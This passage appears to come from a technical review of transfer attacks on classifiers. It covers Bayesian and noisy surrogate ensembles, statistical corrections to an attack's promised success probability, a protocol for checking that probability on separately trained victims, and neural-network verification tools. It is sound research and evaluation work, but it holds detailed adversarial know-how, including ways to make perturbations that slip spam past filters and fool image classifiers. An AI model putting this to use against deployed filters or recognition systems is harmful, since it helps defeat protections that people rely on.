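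A network's parameters also vary when the training data do not, because training starts from random weights and uses random batches of examples.

### The victim as a draw from a posterior

*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) bases an attack on this randomness in training. The attacker knows the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its training data and its weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but does not know the weights and cannot query the victim.

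Such an attacker can produce possible victims by repeating the victim's training from new random starts. The resulting networks are called a deep ensemble. If the attacker also uses the victim's optimiser, each network is an exact draw from the distribution of possible victims. But training a large image classifier many times takes a lot of computation.

Gubri and colleagues therefore sample weights from a Bayesian posterior instead. The posterior gives higher probability to weights that fit the training data well, and weight decay acts as a normal prior centred on zero. They argue that trained weights approximately follow this distribution. As evidence, they cite a strong correlation between the probability that training produces a given function and that function's posterior probability.

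This is an empirical claim about neural networks. It fails for logistic regression, where refitting to the same data gives the same parameters even though the posterior still has some spread. Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that a proof for networks would strengthen their case.

Their attack solves

minimise (1/S) Σ p(y₀ | x0 + δ; θₛ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ₁ to θ_S are the sampled sets of weights and p is the probability that a network gives the true label. Existing attacks need little modification. Each step follows the gradient of one sampled network and the next step uses another, so adding samples does not lengthen the attack.

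### Sampling in cycles

Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a random batch of examples. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics adds random noise to these adjustments. With the right amount of noise, the weights keep moving and visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

In practice, the process can stay near one optimum for a long time. The cyclical version starts each cycle with a high learning rate and then lowers it. The high rate makes the steps large enough to reach a new region. Towards the end of each cycle, the attacker adds the noise and saves several sets of weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, five cycles of 45 passes through the data produced 15 networks.

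Gubri and colleagues tested this method on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST. They attacked only images that the victim labelled correctly, using an iterative gradient attack that limited either the Euclidean norm of the perturbation or the largest change in any pixel. The table gives the percentage of altered images that fooled a victim with the same architecture as the surrogate.

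| Dataset and size limit | One network | Five networks | Fifteen networks | Cyclical sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Euclidean | 65.0 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 57.8 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 43.2 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 77.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
| MNIST, Euclidean | 17.2 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, per pixel | 34.5 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 41.5 |

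On ImageNet, cyclical sampling needed roughly a third of the training to do about as well as five independently trained networks. The saving reported in the abstract is larger, at 2.4 exaflops (2.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) instead of 11.6 for a 94% success rate. However, the ratio in the paper's detailed results is 2.84 for this attack, which implies about 6.7 exaflops for the ensemble. The 6.7 figure is more plausible, because five networks already reach 94.5% and 11.6 exaflops would be enough to train eight or nine.

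The large gains under the Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10 and MNIST arose instead because the attack failed on the ensembles of independently trained networks. Their gradient was practically zero on 59% of CIFAR-10 images and 91% of MNIST images, so a gradient attack had almost nothing to follow. For cyclical samples, the figures were 3% and 11%. The independent networks were still good examples of possible victims. Under the per-pixel limit, where the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, fifteen of them beat cyclical sampling on all three datasets.

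One MNIST result fits poorly with the posterior explanation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Gubri and colleagues describe as a gold standard for training Bayesian networks, produced the worst surrogates. On a small network with the per-pixel limit, its altered images fooled the victim 1.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a single ordinary network. Gradients vanished on 86% of images for the Monte Carlo samples and 78% for ordinary networks, so vanishing gradients probably don't explain the whole gap. But the sampler used settings from an earlier study, and its prior may not have matched the victim's weight decay.

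When the victim's architecture was unknown, the attacker sampled weights for four other architectures. On ImageNet with the Euclidean limit, this fooled the victim on 82% to 96% of images, depending on the victim's architecture, compared with 54% to 84% when the attacker used one ordinary network per architecture. Sampling weights for a single, wrongly guessed architecture was much less effective. Perturbations computed from samples of ResNet-50 fooled EfficientNet-B0, a network designed for mobile devices, on only about 40% of images.

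### Surrogates that are less like the victim

Later methods improved transfer without trying to reproduce the distribution of victims. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) add normally distributed noise, with the same variance for every weight, to one trained network and attack the resulting collection of networks. They can also fine-tune the network so that its noisy copies classify well. Another version uses SWAG, which replaces this noise with a normal distribution fitted to the weights that the network passes through during training.

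On CIFAR-10, they attacked six victim models whose architectures all differed from the surrogate's. The average success rate was 43% with an ordinary surrogate, 57% with noise, 79% with noise and fine-tuning, and 83% with all of these plus SWAG. On ImageNet, they report outperforming other recent methods by roughly 19 percentage points. They later extended the approach by treating the input as random too.

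The six victims have different architectures from the attacker's network, so their parameters could not have been drawn from the attacker's distribution. Li and colleagues choose equal noise in every direction because they consider the true distribution of victims "nearly infeasible to estimate in practice". The share of noisy copies that an altered image fools therefore does not estimate the probability that the image will fool a victim.

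Gubri's dissertation extends this approach with LGV, which continues training an existing network for a few passes at a constant, high learning rate and collects weights along the way. Used alone, LGV beat four established transfer techniques and their combinations by 1.8 to 59.9 percentage points. It did so even though the high learning rate makes the surrogates less accurate on ordinary images, and so less like a well-trained victim. Gubri attributes the better transfer to the surrogates' flatter loss surfaces. If the loss changes little around the altered image, a mismatch between surrogate and victim weakens the attack less.

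### An average probability is not a success rate

Minimising the average probability of the true label can select a perturbation that fools fewer victims than another would, as the earlier example with ten victims showed. The average is also a poor indicator of how many victims a given perturbation fools.

Suppose there are two classes and the victims' average probability for the true label is 0.4. A victim misclassifies the input when its own probability for the true label is below 0.5. If every victim gives 0.4, the perturbation fools them all. But if just over 20% of victims give 0 and the rest give slightly more than 0.5, the average is also 0.4 and the perturbation fools only the first group.

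If the average is m, the perturbation succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − 2m of the victims, by the same reasoning as for the averages used in counterfactual explanations.

The guarantee is much weaker with more classes. With C classes, a victim can predict the true label when its probability is just above 1/C, so the guaranteed fraction is 1 − Cm. With ten classes, an average true-label probability of 0.4 is consistent with fooling every victim or none. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, guaranteeing 95% would require an average of 0.00005.

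In practice, these attacks usually maximise the average loss, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the true label's probability. This can select a different perturbation from minimising the average probability, although Li and colleagues write the two as equivalent. Suppose one perturbation gives two victims true-label probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.79. The average probability is 0.4 in both cases, but the average loss is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 2.42 for the second. Maximising the loss therefore selects the second, which fools only one of the two victims.

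To claim that one altered image succeeds with probability α, the attacker has to estimate the fraction of victim networks it fools. The success rates in the table above are fractions of images instead. The estimate requires fresh networks drawn from a plausible distribution of victims. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training data can produce these networks by repeating its training.

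Cyclical samples are a poor substitute for independent networks. Networks saved in the same cycle resemble each other, so fifteen cyclical samples provide less evidence than fifteen independent networks would.

This means that testing the claim takes far more compute than the attack. The test described earlier needs at least 59 fresh victims for α = 0.95, and training 59 copies of ResNet-50 would take about 80 exaflops, or 34 times the compute for the cyclical surrogate. The attacker could reuse the 59 networks to test perturbations of other images, as long as the networks were not used to find those perturbations.

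The attacker would also have to let the perturbation's size depend on α, whereas Gubri and colleagues use one size limit for every image in a dataset.

### How predictable transfer is

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, counted how many victim models each altered image fooled. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims on MNIST, all with the same architecture and data but different starting weights. They made 100 different perturbations for each of 1,000 images. An altered image fooled 8% of the victims on average, and very few of the original images averaged 80% or more across their 100 perturbations.

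They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 100 images and a larger type of network. The average rose to 36%, but altered images that fooled every victim were still extremely rare. Katzir and Elovici conclude that it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a particular example will fool a particular victim. In their view, this makes transfer attacks unattractive to anyone who cannot risk failure. Their example is a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, who would not accept a 20% chance of detection.

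Much of Katzir and Elovici's low success rate comes from their attack, which searches along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves the altered image very close to it. Transfer is unreliable there even between linear classifiers. They did not test whether larger perturbations would have transferred more reliably.

Their CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that success may be more predictable than they conclude. They report a standard deviation of 0.45 for the altered images' success probabilities, which average 0.36. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is 0.48, which would require every image to fool either all of the victims or none. If the reported figure is correct, most images must have fooled either nearly all of the victims or hardly any. Testing an image on a few extra networks would then predict well whether it would fool the next one.

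Katzir and Elovici also compared two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. For each perturbation made on one surrogate, they made a matching one on the other. The paired perturbations had the same outcome 80% of the time, but only 27% of the time when examples that fooled no victim were excluded. They take this as evidence that laboratory tests cannot predict transfer. But the two surrogates produced different perturbations, so the comparison shows how much success depends on the surrogate used to generate the perturbation, not whether additional networks could predict the success of a fixed perturbation.

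Uncertainty about the type of model is a more serious obstacle. When Katzir and Elovici tested the MNIST perturbations on 100 random forests, the average success rate was 74%, compared with 8% for the networks. The correlation between an altered image's success on the forests and on the networks was only 0.24. An attacker who estimated the success probability on one type of model would learn little about the probability on the other.

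Elovici later co-authored *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022), which reached a more favourable conclusion for attackers. It defines the "expected transferability" of an altered input as the probability that it fools a model drawn at random from the possible victims, which is the quantity the chance constraint limits. Levy and colleagues estimate this probability by counting how many additional surrogates the input fools, then use the input with the highest estimate.

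Choosing inputs at random succeeded about 20% of the time in the experiments. Ranking them first raised the success rate to nearly the highest possible, and to 100% in some scenarios. Ranking helps an attacker who has many malware files and needs only one to evade detection. An attacker with a single image can rank different perturbations of it instead.

An attacker can rank inputs correctly even when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If the estimates for three inputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but the true values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the attacker still picks the best one. The highest of many estimates also tends to be too high, because choosing it partly selects for inputs that happened to do well on the surrogates used. Levy and colleagues point out that with few surrogates the counts are too coarse to separate many inputs. Ten surrogates allow only eleven possible scores. They propose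 a heuristic score to improve the ranking, but an attacker who wants to state a success probability would still need to test the chosen input on fresh networks.

### Theory and experiments since 2025

Recent theoretical work has mostly dealt with other quantities. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) relates the flatness of the surrogate's loss around an altered input to an upper bound on the gap between the surrogate's and victim's losses. Knowing such a bound could guarantee success. If the surrogate's loss exceeded the bound by more than ln C, where C is the number of classes, the victim would give the true label a probability below 1/C and would therefore predict another class. But the gap depends on the victim's loss, which an attacker without access to the victim cannot calculate.

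In *Contract And Conquer* (2026), the attacker trains a smaller surrogate to imitate a particular victim and gradually shrinks the region it searches for an adversarial example. Under what the paper calls mild assumptions on the surrogate, this method is guaranteed to find, within a fixed number of iterations, an example that fools the victim. Training the surrogate requires the victim's answers, so the guarantee does not help an attacker who cannot query the victim.

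Experiments have given conflicting results about which surrogates transfer best. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that models trained to resist adversarial examples make better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no such pattern among 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. It ranked the models by robustness, picked one from each tenth of the ranking and used each to attack the others with nine methods. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, but the experiment could also have missed a moderate relationship.

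The choice of surrogate can also distort reported success rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) obtained high transfer rates by changing the surrogate under a commonly used test protocol, and concluded that the protocol can overestimate transferability. The best published rate may therefore overstate the success probability for an attacker who must choose a surrogate without testing it on the victim.

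## Checking that the promised probability is delivered

An attacker can use Gubri's formula to compute a perturbation from a required success probability without training any victims. The probability entered into the formula is the nominal probability, and the delivered probability is the share of independently trained victims that the altered input fools. The two agree only if the attacker's estimate of the distribution of the victims' parameters is correct.

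### What Gubri measured

Gubri fitted three logistic regressions to Spambase. One used iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), the usual routine in statistics. The other two used liblinear, a machine-learning library, with and without a ridge penalty. He then calculated the intensity that one spam email needs for α = 0.95.

| Fit | Accuracy on new email | Intensity (λ) | Surrogate's probability of spam after the change | Implied standard deviation of the victim's score |
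|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRLS, no penalty | 92.61% | 12.06 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷⁴% | 106 |
| liblinear, no penalty | 92.75% | 1.33 | 1.0% | 2.8 |
| liblinear, ridge | 92.75% | 1.28 | 2.0% | 2.4 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper itself. A spam probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷⁴% corresponds to a score of about −174. At α = 0.95 the expected score lies 1.645 standard deviations below zero, so one standard deviation is about 106.

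The size of a perturbation depends on both its intensity and the length of the step to the boundary, which differs between fits. One slope in the IRLS fit is −48.08, so the step for this email is at most 0.33 long and the final perturbation at most 4.0. The same slope is −3.07 in the liblinear fit, where the step is probably longer. The perturbations may therefore differ in size much less than the intensities do.

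At α = 0.9, the median intensity across the test emails was slightly higher for the unpenalised liblinear fit than for the ridge fit. Intensities varied widely between emails. Gubri concludes that multiplying every perturbation by the same factor is a poor way to improve transfer.

His other experiment used 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs and a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. The classifier was right on 73% of its training images but only 58% of new ones, which he attributes to overfitting and to classes that no linear boundary separates. He altered two photographs, the mislabelled cat discussed earlier and a correctly labelled cat, and reports that people cannot see the changes. For the correctly labelled cat, the intensity of the perturbation rose with α. Across the test set, the intensities varied more as α rose from 0.75 to 0.95.

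For both experiments, Gubri reports the perturbation intensities and the surrogate's own predictions. He does not train separate victim models and count how many the altered inputs fool, so the paper contains no evidence that perturbations with a nominal success probability of 0.95 fool 95% of victims. His code and both datasets are public, so anyone could run this check.

### The surrogate is an estimate too

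Even if every other assumption holds, the delivered probability is lower than the nominal one. Gubri treats the victim's parameters as scattered around the surrogate's, but both sets scatter around the true parameters β. Write the surrogate's parameters as β + e_s and the victim's as β + e_v, where the errors have covariances Σ_s and Σ_v. Separate training samples make the errors independent, so the difference between the two sets of parameters has covariance

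Σ_s + Σ_v.

An attacker who knows nothing else about β (a flat prior, in Bayesian terms) should therefore treat the victim's parameters as normally distributed, with the surrogate's parameters as the mean and this sum as the covariance.

Gubri uses Σ_s alone. Covariances shrink in proportion to sample size, so with n_s training examples for the surrogate and n_v for the victim, the sum equals (1 + n_s/n_v)Σ_s. A perturbation designed with the normal quantile z then delivers

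Φ( z / √(1 + n_s/n_v) ).

With equal samples and a nominal 0.95, this gives the 0.88 mentioned earlier. To deliver 0.95, the attacker needs a quantile of 1.645 × √2 = 2.326, which corresponds to a nominal 0.99.

Rescaling the covariance to the victim's sample size, as suggested earlier, does not solve the problem and can make it worse. The table gives the delivered probability for a nominal probability of 0.95.

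| Victim's training data | Using Σ_s | Using Σ_v | Using Σ_s + Σ_v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the surrogate's | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Equal to the surrogate's | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Four times the surrogate's | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

A victim with a lot of data has precise parameters, but the attacker still doesn't know where they are centred. The earlier calculation for a victim with four times the surrogate's data didn't include this uncertainty, so its intensity of 1.19 would fool the victim with a probability of only 0.77.

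The correction replaces Σ with Σ_s + Σ_v wherever it appears, in the quadratic or in the cone constraint. How much this enlarges the perturbation depends on the direction. In the two-feature example with equal samples, the norm of the scaled perpendicular step rises from 3.10 to 10.94, while the smallest perturbation in any direction grows only from 2.40 to 2.62. The highest success probability along the perpendicular line falls from 0.994 to about 0.96.

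Statisticians make the same adjustment when they predict a new observation instead of estimating an average. If a population has standard deviation σ, the mean of n observations has standard error σ/√n, but the error in using that mean to predict one more observation has standard deviation σ√(1 + 1/n). The attacker needs the adjustment because they are predicting another estimate. For the same reason, a 95% confidence interval for a mean contains the mean of an equally large repeat sample only about 83% of the time.

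The figure of 0.88 is an average over surrogates. With equal samples, half of all surrogates produce a perturbation that fools at least 95% of victims, but for one in ten the perturbation fools fewer than about 64%. The correction raises the average to 0.95 but still leaves one surrogate in ten below about 85%. An attacker who wants 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.95 needs a quantile of 3.29, which corresponds to a nominal probability of 0.9995. Statisticians call this stricter statement a tolerance interval.

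The flat prior is reasonable for a few well-estimated features but poor for thousands of noisy ones. With that many noisy features, the noise in the perpendicular step, described earlier, lowers the success rate further. Suppose an email has a true score of 10, each fitted model's score for it has a standard deviation of 1, and the slopes' sampling variances sum to a tenth of ‖w‖². With very many features, the step itself adds almost no variance, so an attacker aiming for a nominal probability of 0.95 lowers the surrogate's score by about 11.6. The victim's score falls by only about 10.6 on average, so the delivered probability is about 0.67, well below 0.88.

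An attacker can estimate this loss by fitting two surrogates to separate samples. The noise in their slopes is independent, so the dot product of the two slope vectors estimates ‖w‖² without the upward bias that noise adds to a single surrogate's squared norm. Dividing the dot product by one surrogate's squared norm estimates the fraction of the planned score change that carries over to a victim.

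### Classes that are almost separable

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) reviews the conditions under which logistic regression has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. If some linear rule labels every training example correctly, the classes are completely separated, and making the rule's parameters larger always improves the fit. The estimate also doesn't exist under quasi-complete separation, where a linear rule puts no example on the wrong side of the boundary but leaves some exactly on it.

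One word can cause quasi-complete separation in a spam filter if it appears in some legitimate emails but in no spam. A rule based only on this word misclassifies no email and leaves every email without the word on the boundary. Fitting then drives the word's slope towards minus infinity, so the reported value depends on when the software stops.

Near-separation is enough to make the normal approximation fail. Suppose a word appears in 5% of legitimate emails and 0.1% of spam, and each company trains its filter on 1,000 emails of each kind. About 37% of the training sets will contain no spam with that word, and a filter that uses only this word will have no finite slope when trained on them. Many of the other filters will have a moderate slope of around −4, so a normal distribution can't describe how the slope varies across companies.

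Gubri's IRLS fit has the symptoms, although he doesn't identify their cause. One slope is −48.08, and its variance is 1,332.74 larger under IRLS than under liblinear. The next largest difference between the two covariance matrices is 12.56. The slope's standard error is therefore at least 36.5, so the estimate is at most 1.32 standard errors from zero and would not pass an ordinary significance test. A feature that occurs almost only in legitimate email would explain this.

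It would also explain why the same training data give such different variances. The matrix H weights each training email by π(1 − π). If this feature equals 1 in an email and the other terms sum to zero, the weight is about 0.045 for a slope of −3 and about 10⁻²¹ for a slope of −48. With the steeper slope, emails that contain the feature contribute almost nothing to H, so its inverse becomes very large.

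If nearly all of the standard deviation of 106 comes from the step, the success probability along Gubri's line levels off at about 0.96, which would fit his observation that the IRLS intensities explode sooner than the others as α approaches 1. But the calculated variance may be too large or too small. If real IRLS victims vary less than the formula implies, an intensity of 12.06 is far larger than necessary. If liblinear stopped before reaching the maximum, the formula for maximum-likelihood estimates doesn't describe its victims either, and 1.33 may be too small.

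Linear programming can detect exact separation. Candès and Sur code the two classes as y = 1 and y = −1 and maximise the sum of y(b₀ + b·x) over the training examples, keeping every term at zero or above and every coefficient between −1 and 1. A positive maximum means the classes are separated. This test does not detect near-separation, so the attacker should also refit with a tighter stopping rule and more iterations. If the slope keeps growing and its standard error grows faster, the classes may be nearly separated.

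### Many features for the amount of data

Separation also becomes likely when there are many features. Candès and Sur prove that, for normally distributed features unrelated to evenly balanced labels, large datasets are almost always separated once the number of features exceeds half the number of examples. The threshold drops to about a quarter if 90% of the examples belong to one class, and it falls towards zero as the features become more informative.

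The photographs of cats and dogs were close to this limit, with about one feature for every two images. Pixels are not normally distributed, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but an unpenalised fit would probably still have had no finite estimate. The ridge penalty makes the estimate finite, but it doesn't make the classical covariance formula reliable with so many features relative to images.

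Below the threshold, the estimates exist, but the classical standard deviations are too small, by a factor of about 1.8 in the simulation by Sur and Candès described earlier. If an attacker uses these standard deviations and also ignores the surrogate's error, a perturbation designed to fool the classifier with probability 0.95 does so with probability of about 0.74.

Adjusting for sample size also becomes harder. Classical theory implies that doubling the data reduces the standard deviation of a slope by 29%. According to Sur and Candès's figures, going from 4,000 to 8,000 examples with 800 features halves it. The estimated slopes also fall from about 1.50 times their true values to 1.17 times. A surrogate and a victim fitted to samples of different sizes therefore differ in the size of their estimated slopes as well as in their spread.

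In *SLOE*, Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021) measured how often nominal 90% intervals for predicted probabilities contained the true probability. With 4,000 examples, coverage by the standard intervals began to fall once there were fewer than about 20 examples per feature. On a heart disease dataset with 136 training examples and 20 features, they estimated that the fitted scores were inflated by 40%. For one patient without heart disease, the standard interval for the probability of disease lay entirely above 99.8%.

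Spambase has 57 features and 4,601 emails, or about 80 emails per feature, so this problem probably doesn't account for Gubri's IRLS result. But the rule of 20 comes from simulations with well-behaved features, unlike words that occur in very few emails.

The correction depends on how widely the true scores vary across inputs, which nobody observes. Yadlowsky and colleagues instead use the variation of the fitted scores, computing each training example's score as if the model had been fitted without that example. They approximate all these scores with one fit and one matrix inversion. In every setting they considered practical, the corrected intervals kept their 90% coverage.

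The theory behind the correction doesn't cover perturbations along the surrogate's slopes. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* proves that weighted sums of the slopes are approximately normal, but only for weights that are nearly unrelated to the true slopes, and these perturbations are deliberately aligned with the true slopes. An attacker can still use the corrected variance as an approximation, but should check the result on separately trained victims. The correction also doesn't work for separated data, because its equations have no unique solution there, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes.

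### A victim fitted in another way

If the attacker is wrong about the victim's solver, penalty or population, the assumed parameter distribution can have the wrong centre as well as the wrong spread. If the victim's expected score at the altered input is d standard deviations higher than calculated, the delivered probability is Φ(z − d). For a nominal probability of 0.95, the delivered probability falls to 0.87 when d is 0.5 and to 0.74 when d is 1.

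More data makes such a shift more damaging. With four times as many training examples on each side, the standard deviations halve, so a shift that equalled one standard deviation now equals two. The attacker also chooses a smaller perturbation because the parameters seem well known, and the delivered probability falls to about 0.36. The attacker can't detect this from their own data if the company's customers receive different email. A wrong solver is easier to look for, since the attacker can fit the same data with several routines and compare the slopes. The three Spambase fits show that accuracy is a poor guide.

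The ridge penalty also matters because a defender can choose it, and Gubri repeated the Spambase calculation over a wide range of penalties. Intensities were unstable when the penalty was very weak, which he regards as good for the defender, and small when it was very strong, which he attributes to the small variance of the parameters. When the penalty was strong enough to reduce accuracy, intensities moved to zero, the value for an email that victims already mislabel often enough. He suggests that a defender may have to trade accuracy against security.

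Gubri's explanation is incomplete. In the earlier ridge example, the penalty helped the attacker by turning the perpendicular direction towards better-estimated features, without making any slope relatively more certain. A lower intensity also does not necessarily mean a smaller perturbation, because the penalty changes the step that the intensity multiplies. The sweep would be more informative if Gubri had reported the perturbation norms and counted successes.

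Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, did count successful attacks, on neural networks. They varied four training settings, including the learning rate and weight decay (the counterpart of a ridge penalty), and tested the resulting networks against a transfer attack and a query attack. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings. The query attack used up to 500 predictions from the network under attack. Both could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The table gives the percentage of images whose label stayed the same under attack, along with accuracy on unaltered images.

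| Dataset and learning rate | Accuracy | Survived transfer attack | Survived query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 47 | 20 | 12 |

A high learning rate acts as regularisation and produces smoother networks. Lowering it made the victim more resistant to transfer attacks but more vulnerable to query attacks. Reducing weight decay also helped against transfer attacks, though much less for ensembles trained on the full dataset. At most about 27% of labels were preserved for those ensembles, compared with 65% for ensembles whose members trained on separate parts of the data.

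These results agree with Gubri's suggestion that strong regularisation helps an attacker who relies on a surrogate. However, the surrogates kept the default settings while the victims' settings changed, so some of the protection may come from the victim no longer resembling the surrogates. An attacker who knew the victim's learning rate could train surrogates the same way and might regain some of the lost attack success. On ImageNet, the defence also lowered accuracy by 22 points while adding 9 points of protection against transfer.

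### Counting successes on separate victims

An evaluator with enough data can check the delivered probability directly:

1. Set aside the inputs to be altered, and divide the remaining data into separate training sets, one for the surrogate and one for each victim. Each victim's set should have the size the attacker assumes.
2. Fit the victims with the assumed solver, penalty and stopping rule.
3. Compute each input's perturbation from the surrogate alone, at several values of α.
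4. For each input and each α, count the victims that mislabel the altered input, and calculate a binomial confidence interval.
5. Plot the delivered probability against the nominal one.
6. Repeat with other surrogates.

Twenty victims are too few to estimate the probability precisely. If 19 of 20 mislabel an input, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to nearly 100%. If 88 of 100 do, the interval runs from about 80% to 94%, which is enough to reject a true probability of 95%. The 59-victim test described earlier needs fewer victims than this but gives only a pass or a fail.

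Using several surrogates matters because a single one may happen to deliver 0.99 or 0.64 even when the method works as the theory predicts. A surrogate's errors also affect all the inputs it is used on, so adding inputs doesn't average them out. The interval for the overall rate should treat each surrogate, with all its inputs and victims, as one observation.

Plotting several values of α helps identify what went wrong, as these calculated probabilities show. The middle columns assume that the surrogate and the victims have equal samples. The last column leaves out the surrogate's error.

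| Nominal | Surrogate's error ignored | Surrogate's error ignored and standard deviations too small (0.56 of the true value) | Mean shifted by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

At a nominal probability of 0.95, ignoring the surrogate's error and shifting the mean have almost the same effect. They are easy to distinguish at 0.50, where an error in the spread doesn't change the delivered probability. A curve that starts well below one half suggests a different population or fitting method, or a step that follows noise in the surrogate's slopes. The evaluator should plot inputs that need no perturbation separately.

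There may not be enough data to give 100 victims separate training sets. Victims trained on bootstrap resamples can vary too much when there are many features. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) explains that simulating new labels from the fitted model also produces too much variation, because the fitted slopes are too large and make the classes look easier to separate than they are. Either method can also produce datasets with no finite estimate. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) found that resampling in linear regression overstated the variance of a slope by a factor of about 1.3 for least squares and about 2 for two more robust methods.

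Repeated random halving makes better use of a small dataset. After setting some emails aside to alter, the evaluator splits the rest of Spambase in two, fits the surrogate to one half and a victim to the other, records which altered emails succeed, and repeats with a new split. The surrogate and victim in each split share no training emails, so the average success rate includes the surrogate's error. The splits reuse the same emails, so a binomial interval would be too narrow. Halving the data also means the result applies to training sets of about 2,000 emails instead of 4,000. Finally, every victim is trained on email from the attacker's own population. If the company's email is different, the evaluator would have to train victims on email from another source to measure the effect.

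## Comparison with worst-case robustness certificates

Testing an altered input on separately trained classifiers shows how often that one attack succeeds. A company defending a filter usually wants to rule attacks out. The strongest guarantee of this kind is a worst-case certificate, which shows that no perturbation up to a given size can fool the classifier. The certificate applies to one fixed set of parameters, so only someone who knows them can compute it, normally the company or an evaluator working for it.

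### Proving that one classifier is safe

For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact because it extends to the boundary, which is 1.79 away from x0 = (1, 1) in the two-feature example. Many verification benchmarks instead limit the change to each feature separately. An attacker who can change each feature by up to r can lower the surrogate's score of 4 by at most 3r, so under that limit the certificate extends to r = 4/3.

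The exact distance is much harder to compute for a neural network, so verification tools usually look for a lower limit on the score. For example, a small made-up network has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = max(x + 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x, 0). Its score is h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, and a positive score means class 1. At x = 0 the score is 0.8. Suppose the company wants to prove that changing x by up to 0.5 cannot make the score negative.

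Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. With x between −0.5 and 0.5, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is too low to certify robustness. The calculation combines the lowest value of h₁, which occurs at x = −0.5, with the highest value of h₂, which occurs at x = 0.5.

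Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each bound as a function of x. Over the whole range, h₁ equals x + 1 and h₂ never exceeds 0.5x + 0.25. The score is then at least 0.5x + 0.55, which is never below 0.3, so the network is certified.

When the bounds are too loose, a tool can use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 is enough for the interval method to succeed, with a lower limit of 0.3 on both halves. In larger networks, tools split the input range or handle the on and off cases of a hidden unit separately. They stop when they have proved every part safe or found a perturbation that fools the classifier. With enough time the answer is exact, but k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ parts.

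### How far verification tools reach

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compare seven verification tools on computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN (its α is unrelated to the α used here), combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It settled 2,575 problems on the 16 main benchmarks, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination, run on graphics processors.

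The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the proposers of each benchmark also choose the perturbations. Some problems for the 138-million-parameter image classifier let the attacker change only one pixel, and another benchmark moves a camera by a hundredth of a millimetre. The two vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their proposers simplified them because transformers are hard to verify.

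A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Five of the seven tools returned at least one wrong result, or failed to supply a required counterexample, under at least one of the two scoring rules. α,β-CROWN had no such errors. SobolBox had the worst record. It estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling, and its developer describes its safety claims as "high-confidence but unsound". One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, so any claim of safety on it probably indicates a bug.

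The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but failed on another because of rounding. When they allowed a tolerance of one in a million, five tools had more results counted as wrong. Certificates that barely hold may therefore fail on some machines. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### The order of choices

The surrogate's certificate does not guarantee that the possible victims are robust. The surrogate's minimal perturbation moves x0 by 1.79 and fools half of them. Each victim has its own boundary and therefore its own certified distance. The table compares the share of victims fooled by the best single perturbation of each size with the share that have some adversarial perturbation of that size or smaller. The last column comes from numerical integration over the example's parameter distribution.

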